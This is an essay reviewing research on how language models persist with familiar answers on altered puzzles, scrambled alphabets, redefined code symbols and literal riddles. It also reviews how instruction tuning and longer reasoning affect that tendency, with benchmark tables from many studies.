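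In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be repeating solutions from its training data. They tested it on puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, some of which required moving two places instead of one, and it did much worse. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then f z t n should become f z t j, because j follows n in that alphabet. A model that kept using the ordinary alphabet would answer f z t o.

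*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended the test to several scrambled alphabets and alphabets of symbols. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), people averaged 75.3%, while GPT-3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. Lewis and Mitchell took the results as evidence that the models' ability was less general than people's.

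Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled puzzles also test counting. To move a letter along an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to find the letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at this. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up letter positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

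This makes counting a plausible cause of the failures, but the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. The prompt for the version without code asked only for the answer. The version with code could write out its reasoning at length, and the researchers asked again whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning rather than the code. The version with code attempted only 120 puzzles in total.

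Lewis and Mitchell borrowed the comprehension check from Wu and colleagues and asked the models for the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. A model that can name the letter after n has what it needs to replace the n in f z t n with the next letter, so if it still gets that puzzle wrong, trouble with counting is a poor explanation. The check is less conclusive for puzzles that involve moving two places or repairing a whole sequence.

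The best measure of habit here is how often the models answered f z t o. Webb and colleagues classified errors differently and found that 46% of GPT-4's mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data. For instance, a model might conclude that the last letter always becomes w and answer f z t w, which is a reasonable reading of a single example and doesn't depend on the ordinary alphabet. So nearly half of GPT-4's mistakes were probably not due to habit, and the rest could as easily be due to miscounting as to habit.

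Newer results suggest that some language models can solve the scrambled puzzles. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 600 puzzles with one-place moves and 600 with two-place moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, solved 99.2% of the one-place puzzles and 97.3% of the two-place puzzles. People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues had solved 51.5% of the two-place puzzles. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 90.5% and 85.3%, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 solved 58.7% and 29.5%. All of these puzzles use the same scrambled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so the newest models may have seen it in training.

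### How much of the gap remains

A harder version of the same test swaps the meanings of symbols in computer code. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models small programs with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one condition, the rules swapped familiar operators, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which appears in hardly any text, replaced the operators. Both conditions require the model to follow the supplied rules, but only the first also requires it to ignore the symbols' familiar meanings.

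| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ, 32 billion weights | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, with chain of thought | 77% | 48% | 2% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap, while GPT-5 mini lost 20 points because of the symbols' old meanings. Misreading the rules is unlikely to be the cause, because most models scored near the maximum on a preliminary test of matching rules with descriptions. But the notation still affected scores. When Thimmaiah and colleagues supplied the rules in a second, less finely divided notation, QwQ's score with swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%.

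A single lapse into the usual meaning can spoil a program's final result, so even rare lapses can lower scores on whole programs substantially. If a program needs 20 steps and a model reverts to the old meaning in 1% of them, it will finish only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of such programs correctly. The typical program in the table took about 20 steps, so GPT-5 mini could have scored 79% while following the new rules nearly all of the time.

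On very long programs, the swapped meanings are only part of the difficulty. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% on them with the usual symbols. Its score fell by 20 to 22 points with unfamiliar symbols, depending on the notation, and by 30 to 43 points with swapped symbols. Since the unfamiliar symbols have no usual meaning, between half and three-quarters of the drop with swapped symbols may have nothing to do with persistence.

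Recovery is also incomplete in arithmetic. GPT-5 answered 83.7% of the questions in *MatheMagic* correctly when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. Some of the remaining errors probably come from a lack of skill. The largest Qwen2.5 model answered only 43.6% of questions correctly when the number base was changed, even with the base stated and 512 examples to learn from.

Some recent failures are plainly persistence, because the wrong answer is exactly what the usual rule gives. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) describes a logic exercise in which AB normally means "A and B", but the prompt defines it as A + B, which means "A or B". The task is to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". The usual rule gives B. The new definition gives A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must hold. GPT and Gemini both answered B, while Claude applied the new definition.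 Claude persisted on a different prompt, however. A NAND gate is an electronic component that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, but the prompt described it as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected this description and used the standard definition, whereas GPT accepted the new one. These examples are too few to establish how common such errors are, but they show that a model can override one familiar meaning and keep to another.

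Similar gaps appear when the facts change but the rules stay the same. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asks the same questions about an original database and an altered copy. GPT-5.4 Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look something up. On the hardest questions, which require combining several tables, its accuracy fell from 77.0% on the original to 58.1% on the copy, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 94.6% to 89.2%.

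## Do current models still give the stock answer to an altered puzzle?

A small change to a well-known puzzle can make the stock answer wrong. Models released up to early 2026 often gave that answer anyway. The best models of late 2026 seem to make this mistake much less often, although the newest test is only partly about altered puzzles.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which a hundred people walk past a row of a hundred closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, and the third changes every third one, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. The pattern continues up to the hundredth person, and ten lockers end up open. (Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number, and only the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 have an odd number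 of divisors.) In the altered puzzle only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. One of Google's Gemini models answered 10 to both puzzles.

The altered puzzle contains neither an instruction to avoid the familiar answer, 10, nor the new answer, so like Redefine it is closer to outcome devaluation than Memo Trap is. Unlike a sum in base 9, the altered puzzle is also easier than the original, so a wrong answer is less likely to be due to lack of skill.

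### Trivialized puzzles in old and new settings

Malek and colleagues collected 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and made each one trivial with as small an edit as possible. Four people graded the answers of ten models. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the trivialized puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, to test whether the familiar wording caused the mistakes. The table shows results for six of the models.

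| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Trivialized (97) | Trivialized (64) | Trivialized, new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

On the full set, all ten models did worse on the trivialized puzzles than on the originals. The gap ranged from 13 points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

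The size of these gaps depends partly on selection, because the puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still got the altered version wrong and to try a different edit if the models got it right. As with the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the scores show that small edits can mislead models, but they don't measure how often a typical edit would.

A model can also get the right answer by following the old solution. In another of the puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 from the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4,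 none of which is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no.

The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it went through the original argument about multiples of 3 and found that it no longer ruled out maroon. That doesn't prove that all the chameleons can turn maroon, and o1 never mentioned the obvious pairing.

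Malek and colleagues looked for traces of the original solutions in what eight models wrote. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Six of those 38 still reached the right answer, and 32 were wrong, including 22 that were almost exactly the original solution. Since o1 got 39 puzzles wrong in all, about four in five of its mistakes contained some trace of the original. GPT-4o's proportion was about the same, at 63 of 78. These counts are better evidence of persistence than an accuracy score because they come from reading what the models wrote.

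The new settings turned the chameleons, for example, into football fans who switch clubs when they meet, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. All nine models tested this way did better than in the old setting, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. But GPT-4o still got 48% of the puzzles wrong, compared with 67% before, so the familiar wording seems to account for less than a third of its mistakes.

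The two results are compatible if models recognize a puzzle by its structure as well as its wording. A puzzle about fans who convert in pairs is still recognizably the chameleon puzzle, and could prompt the same proof. The comparison is also biased because the researchers had o1 and a Gemini model write the new versions, and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. This filter made the new versions easier for at least those two models. For o3, the difference between the settings is only about three puzzles, which could easily be chance.

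### Wrong answers and unclear puzzles

On a later set of altered puzzles, even the best model got about 40% wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations of 25 well-known puzzles, with answers that differed from the originals. They report that the leading models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. On the variations, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five small open models ranged from 22.1% (Mistral) to 49.7% (Qwen).

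"Phantom recall" is their term for giving a remembered solution that no longer fits. In one of the original puzzles, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variation, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can never meet head-on. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all answered 3/4 to this version.

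However, the variation is oddly worded, since a choice with only one possible result is not random. One response openly reinterpreted the phrase as picking a direction at random, much as reasoning models sometimes rewrite a question before answering it. A person might also have taken the phrase for a mistake.

Another item has a more serious problem, because a careful reader could easily miss the intended answer. A condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the usual version the lions have not eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is safe. All three models chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or too weak to attack, which plainly comes from the original riddle. The intended answer is the room of fires, apparently because the puzzle says they are in a fireplace,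 and a model could miss this even if it rejected the old answer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that the models did much worse than people on the variations, but they give no human score, so it is hard to tell how many items are unclear. They also say that phantom recall and needlessly elaborate reasoning dominated the errors, but they don't report how many wrong answers were the familiar one. The 40% of items that o3 missed is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often it gave the familiar answer in this set.

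The researchers then tried a stricter prompt, which banned memorized solutions and unstated assumptions and told the model to check its answer against the question. The open models improved by 5 to 10 points, but the best of them still got 44% of the variations wrong. Since the prompt also laid out a procedure for solving the puzzle, the ban may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Literal questions phrased as riddles

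*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from a riddle. In the original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? His horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes one night after Sunday.

The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and asked nine models each question ten times, requesting one answer and a one-sentence explanation. None of the models ran in a reasoning mode. On average, they answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the literal questions correctly. The researchers do not report keeping only questions that models got wrong, so 50.7% is probably a fairer estimate of how well models handle such changes than the scores on the puzzles of Malek and colleagues.

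They also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. For six of the nine models, the table shows the share of riddles each completed almost exactly, alongside its accuracy.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost exactly | Correct on real riddles | Correct on literal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
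| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model knew the wording of a riddle, the more often it solved the riddle and the less often it answered the literal version correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for the literal version. The second figure would lower a model's accuracy on a literal question from 50% to about 43%. We would expect this pattern if h, the strength of the familiar answer, rises with exposure. However, the effect is moderate, and recall of a question's wording is only a rough guide to h.

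Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the riddles and solved almost all of them, yet Gemini scored 51 points higher on the literal questions. This is the largest difference in the table, and memory cannot explain it. Gemini could evidently recall the riddles well and still respond to the change. In the notation of the earlier sections, the two models seem to have a similar h and a very different g.

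The model had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the wrong answers to literal questions, or about 45% of all responses to those questions. Not all of these answers are persistence, because the researchers counted any wordplay or unusual interpretation as looking for a trick, whether the model recited the old trick or invented a new one. The experiment therefore measures a broader tendency to treat anything phrased like a riddle as a riddle.

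The tendency to expect a trick may be sensible. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that nearly everything phrased like a riddle has one. One of their literal questions is "What do you call a fly with wings?", whose answer is "a fly", and hardly anyone would ask this except as a joke. They reply that, whether or not the expectation is reasonable, the models fail to check whether the question needs a trick.

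People showed the opposite pattern when 100 adults each answered three real riddles and three literal questions, getting 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the literal questions right. They looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the literal questions, so the phrasing alone did not mislead them much.

But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the item, and the rest could solve only half of the real riddles, so most of the human participants had no familiar answer to suppress. A closer comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would require people who know the riddles by heart. They might do worse on the literal versions than people who had never heard the originals.

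### Puzzles with a missing clue

A model might also keep answering a puzzle that no longer contains enough information to solve it. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested this on 53 translation puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each puzzle lists phrases or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to translate others. The examples contain all the information the solver needs.

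Majmudar and Filatova deleted one example from each puzzle and told the models to answer "N/A" to any question they could no longer answer from the rest. The puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, has only one example that contains "hoti", the word for "is". Without that example, the puzzle doesn't show how to translate "The meaning of the world is god", so the model should answer "N/A". A model that still writes "hoti" must have got the word from outside the puzzle.

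To choose which examples to delete, they counted, for each example, the questions that needed a word found only in that example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one question needed such a word. They then made two shortened versions of each puzzle, one without the example that had the highest count and one without an example picked at random, for a total of 106.

The models rarely declined to answer. GPT-5.4 declined none of the shortened puzzles whose full versions it had attempted, Gemini 3 Flash declined two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 21. Claude declined about as often when the deleted example was chosen at random as when it was one that mattered for solving the puzzle.

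Average accuracy changed little. Gemini's fell from 73.0% on the full puzzles to 66.2% after the more damaging deletions, while GPT-5.4's fell from 42.5% to 40.6%. Such small drops are unsurprising, because a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions. Majmudar and Filatova therefore also gave Gemini the original answers and asked it whether each shortened puzzle could still be solved. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a shortened version it had labelled unsolvable as on the full puzzle. On seven of those it scored higher, including a Cherokee puzzle on which it rose from 70% to 90%.

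Majmudar and Filatova warn that memorization is only one explanation. The puzzles and their answers are online, so a model may have learned the answers in training. But it may also have learned something of the language or a related one, or work out a missing form from parts of other words. Chance could contribute too, because each model attempted each version only once, and some scores would rise or fall even without a deletion. So could scoring, because a score can stay the same if the model had already got the affected question wrong. The experiment shows clearly that models answer when told to abstain, but it is weak evidence that they are reciting memorized answers.

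### The best models in late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken all the ones used in these experiments. The most recent results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models in late 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some of the questions include a picture. They come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

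The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get everything right if it answered all four questions in a group four times each. By this stricter measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter measure requires 16 correct answers in a row to the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, it would get all 16 answers right on about 70% of them. Its actual score is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated on about 11 of the 544 questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. These failures are at least as consistent as a habit would produce, but consistent failures can have other causes, such as misreading a picture.

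One category, which closely matches the subject of persistence, consists of 13 groups of questions with strict instructions "that require suppressing the model's natural output". Kelly and colleagues give no separate score for it, only for a larger set of 40 groups that also includes arithmetic, sorting and symbol manipulation. On that set, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% by the stricter measure, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon both scored 97.5%.

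From these scores, we can calculate the lowest score each model could have had in the category on suppressing natural output. GPT-6.2 Astra lost 1.7% of 40 groups, or about 0.7 of a group. Even if it lost all of that in the category's 13 groups, it would have scored about 95% on them. The same calculation gives about 92% for the two Gemini models. For Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 83.3% on the larger set, the lower limit is only about 49%, too low to be informative. Across the 18 models, scores in this category averaged 28.5 points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, so the strong results depend partly on giving the model time to reason.

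Models still sometimes give the familiar answer to an altered puzzle. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. Most (73%) came from misreading a picture, and in 8% the model had solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. That 8% is about 440 of nearly 59,000 answers, or less than 1%, counting the small, cheap models as well as the best ones. The rate on altered puzzles alone must be higher, because most of the questions are about something else.

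The choice of questions affects these figures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar test to the variants. The questions are therefore harder for models than ordinary easy questions. This selection lowers the scores of the older models used to make it the most, so it exaggerates the progress since then. GPT-5.5, one of the five, scored 51.7% by the stricter measure, but it would presumably have done better on easy questions chosen without regard to its mistakes. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their mistakes did not affect which questions were written. But the researchers later used answers from models they tested when removing faulty questions and choosing which variant to drop from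 each group.

Comparing models on the same questions is more reliable than combining the studies into a trend, because the choice of puzzles can matter as much as a new generation of models. In 2025, o3 had the best scores, 60% on one set of altered puzzles and 74% on another. The best score was 86% in the first half of 2026 and has been higher since. When models were given the same questions, newer ones generally did better on the trivialized puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the literal riddles. Running those two sets on the models of late 2026 would show how often they still give the stock answer.

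### Altered pictures

Researchers can alter a picture in the same way, by drawing a dog with five legs or adding a stripe to a familiar logo. In the closest experiment here, as Fascendini and colleagues describe it, Tomer Ullman showed image-reading models pictures that resembled famous optical illusions but contained none. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length. Ullman drew lines that differed in length, and the models still reported an illusion.

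That was in 2024, and later results do not show whether the newest models would still count four legs on the five-legged dog. Miscounting caused 23% of the wrong answers in the test by Kelly and colleagues, and in 173 of 303 cases of miscounting, the answer was a near miss. Answering four for the dog would also be a near miss, so these figures do not show whether a model answered from habit or misperceived the image.

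## Do instruction training and longer reasoning reduce persistence?

Instruction training and longer reasoning usually reduce persistence. Instruction training makes a model more responsive to prompts, but it also teaches conventions, such as correct spelling and neat lists, that a later prompt may require the model to drop. Reasoning before answering helps on most of the prize tasks that test familiar answers. But long reasoning led several models from 2025 to treat altered problems as the familiar ones.

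### Better on some tasks, worse on others

In the test by Shi and colleagues, instruction-tuned models ended proverbs as requested far more often than base models did. But instruction training seems to have hurt performance on Resisting Correction, where the model has to copy a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues found stronger inverse scaling on that task in two series of instruction-tuned models. OpenAI trained one series to imitate sample answers that human raters liked, and Anthropic trained the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that predicted human preferences.

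A likely reason is that people prefer correctly spelled answers. If tuning makes "priors" more probable than "prios" in general, then h, the strength of the familiar answer, can rise by more than g, the effect of the instruction to copy. The prompt format may also have contributed to the decline in Anthropic's series, because those models were trained on dialogues and the contest used plain text.

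Both series also included the models that did worst on the prize's Prompt Injection task, where models fail by following the wrong instruction. But OpenAI's tuned series was one of the few to answer any questions correctly on Pattern Match Suppression. The effect of tuning seems to depend on whether the requested answer resembles those the tuning favoured.

### Conventions that tuning may teach

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can drop such conventions on request. They identified conventions in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good answers, and wrote requests that reverse them. One request was for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, with no lists or separate paragraphs. Another was to answer ten easy questions and get only five right.

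The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models graded the answers, and in a validation exercise their grades matched human experts' grades 98% of the time. The table shows scores on the English questions for OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, one tuned to reason at length and the other to answer directly.

| Request | Questions in both languages | o3 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, direct |
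|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out that a question is faulty | 90 | 57% | 6% | 35% |
| Make deliberate language mistakes | 86 | 88% | 57% | 36% |
| Write code without comments | 198 | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Avoid the usual formatting | 82 | 68% | 58% | 22% |
| Answer some easy questions wrongly | 186 | 79% | 58% | 22% |
| Solve a classic type of problem without its usual method | 154 | 71% | 40% | 47% |
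| Follow an instruction that changes partway | 108 | 85% | 65% | 59% |
| Answer under counterfactual conditions | 108 | 82% | 69% | 52% |

On *Inverse IFEval*, o3 had the best overall English score, 75.7%, just ahead of o3-mini and GPT-5. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 50.3%, and a smaller version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning scored 30.4%. The larger Qwen3 without extended reasoning ranked fifth among the tested models on IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Its low score on the newer test is hard to attribute to general trouble following instructions.

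Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to fine-tuning and call them "cognitive inertia". But they tested no base models, so the scores cannot show where the conventions came from. A model could learn from pretraining alone to answer easy questions correctly. Tuning is more likely to have taught models to spell correctly and break up their text, since spelling mistakes and unbroken blocks of text are common on the web and rare in tuning examples. To test whether tuning teaches a convention, a researcher could count how often a base model and its tuned version use lists when the prompt doesn't mention format, and then measure how much an instruction to avoid lists changes each rate.

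The reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better than the direct one on formatting, deliberate language mistakes and deliberately wrong answers. But some of these requests need planning, such as keeping count to get exactly five of ten questions wrong, so reasoning could help even if the direct version had no habit to overcome.

The reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models did worse than the direct versions on faulty questions in both languages, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. One faulty question asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the model should point out that none of them is correct.

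One possible explanation is that developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, which rewards the models for always giving an answer. If so, tuning added this habit. The habit is not inevitable, since o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 all scored between 56% and 63% on the English questions of this type.

### Is a tuned habit a cached value?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same update rule as pretraining, with no reward in it, so a preference learned at that stage is closer to a value-free habit. Reinforcement learning is different. In its simplest form, after the model has written an answer, the training program changes the score of each candidate token i by

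zᵢ ← zᵢ + η(r − b)(1[i = y] − pᵢ)

where y is now the token that the model itself chose, r is the reward for the answer and b is the average reward. The last bracket is the same as in pretraining. The new factor, r − b, reverses the update whenever an answer earns less than average.

Suppose a model begins half of its answers with a list and half with a paragraph, and raters give lists a reward of 1 and paragraphs 0.6, so the average reward b is 0.8. With η at 1, an answer that begins with a list raises the list's score by 0.1 and lowers the paragraph's by 0.1. An answer that begins with a paragraph has the same effect, because its reward is below average. If the rule strengthened whichever opening the model used, regardless of reward, the two effects would cancel out.

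The preference for lists resembles a cached value in that it comes from past reward and stays in the weights when a user asks for no lists. But a cached value is an estimate of reward, which in this example would settle near 1 for lists and 0.6 for paragraphs. The model's scores do not settle there, because the gap between them keeps growing for as long as the model sometimes begins with a paragraph. The gap therefore reflects which answer received more reward, not how much either received.

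Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning also involves an outcome that the response once earned, the raters' approval. A request for no lists is like telling a rat that the lever has stopped producing pellets. This is not quite outcome devaluation, because approval is worth as much as before, but a list would no longer earn it.

Most current chat models have had both kinds of tuning, so a preference for lists could come from repetition, reward or both. Studies of people face the same problem. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) separated repetition from reward by varying how often participants chose an option independently of its value. Options chosen more often in training produced stronger habits in the later test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. A similar experiment on language models would train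 copies of one model to produce lists equally often but for different rewards, then tell each copy to avoid lists.

### One worked example and a chain of thought

Prompting can reduce persistence without further training. Wei and colleagues gave PaLM one worked example before each item, with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 540 billion weights.

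| Task | No added example | One random example | One fixed example | Fixed example with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 40.2% | 57.8% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Redefine | 44.1% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Resisting Correction | 82.7% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

The random examples were other items from the same task, a different one each time. For the chain-of-thought prompts, Wei and colleagues wrote a single example by hand and used it throughout. The difference between the last two columns is therefore the fair measure of what reasoning added. Reasoning added 17 points on Memo Trap, 6 on Redefine and 52 on Pattern Match Suppression, with no gain on Resisting Correction. Comparing chain of thought with the random examples would overstate the gain on Memo Trap and understate it on Pattern Match Suppression.

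The choice of example matters. The fixed example for Pattern Match Suppression shows six stars followed by five @ signs and gives a star as the unexpected last symbol. It does not look much like A, B, A, B, A, and on its own it did not improve accuracy. When the example also included reasoning, which explained that a sixth @ would be predictable and so the answer is a star, PaLM got more than half of the items right.

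An example without reasoning was enough to raise scores on Redefine by 21 to 25 points. The example may have made the request clearer or shown that the usual meaning was not wanted, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

The scoring also changed between conditions. Without a chain of thought, the model chose between two options, as in the contest. With a chain of thought, it had to write the answer exactly, so a model that rambled would score near zero. This probably explains why the smallest PaLM model fell from 55.1% to 4.5% on Memo Trap when reasoning was added to the same example. The stricter scoring also means the table may understate the benefit for the large model.

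Chain of thought did not remove every decline in performance with model size. On Memo Trap, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 90.4%, 8 points more than the largest model.

### Longer reasoning on the prize tasks

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without an example, which lets researchers vary its length. Gema and colleagues varied it on nine of the prize tasks. They could turn off Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning or give it a token budget, but for o3 and o4-mini they could only choose a low, medium or high setting.

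On Resisting Correction, all three models improved as they reasoned for longer. Claude also improved on Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression, while the OpenAI models stayed about level on Redefine. The exception was Memo Trap, where Claude did worse with reasoning than without it, although both OpenAI models improved. Once Claude was reasoning, a larger reasoning budget made no further difference. o3 and o4-mini cannot answer without reasoning, so their results would not show a similar drop between no reasoning and some reasoning.

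Gema and colleagues then wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who were using language models. Of the 812 questions, 92 contained only the paradox, and the rest added one to seven mathematical puzzles as distractions.

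Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when given larger reasoning budgets. Their responses typically began with a comparison to a familiar problem, such as the Birthday Paradox, and then applied that problem's complicated solution.

That decline alone is weak evidence of persistence, because longer reasoning also lowered some models' accuracy on questions that resembled no famous problem. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to count an apple and an orange in a prompt padded with irrelevant probabilities, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. Stronger evidence comes from the paradox questions, where adding distracting puzzles tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Irrelevant material should make a question harder, but Gema and colleagues suggest that it helped here by making the paradox harder to recognize.

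### Reasoning that restores the familiar problem

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found a larger drawback to reasoning. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on ten well-known puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the solution to the usual puzzle about breeding rabbits. Another prompt included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which a model treated as a typo.

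Jang and colleagues describe three kinds of error. In "interpretation overload", the model drifts between several readings of a plain condition. In "input distrust", it treats the condition as a typing or translation mistake. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only part of the prompt. The first two do not look like an automatic response to a cue, because the model writes out reasons for going back to the familiar problem.

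Several of the models can run with or without long reasoning, so the same model can be compared in both modes. The prompt asked for step-by-step work in both modes, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The mathematics columns cover the 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American contest for school pupils.

| Model | Altered AIME, short | Altered AIME, long | Altered puzzles, short | Altered puzzles, long |
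|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 43% | 30% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 43% | 21% | 65% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 46% | 66% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

Long reasoning clearly lowered the scores of both Qwen3 models. It lowered Claude's puzzle score by 20 points and did not change Gemini's. The smaller drops on the AIME problems are within the margin of error. The puzzle scores are also less certain than scores on 80 independent items would be, because the items come from only ten puzzles, and a model that always gives the usual solution to one puzzle will get a whole group of items wrong.

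A model that misread the condition would get the same scores, so Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each response took the condition into account. On the puzzles, the judge found that the smaller Qwen3 model did this in 96% of responses with long reasoning and 84% of responses with short reasoning. Yet the model answered correctly far less often with long reasoning. This is good evidence of persistence if the judge was reliable.

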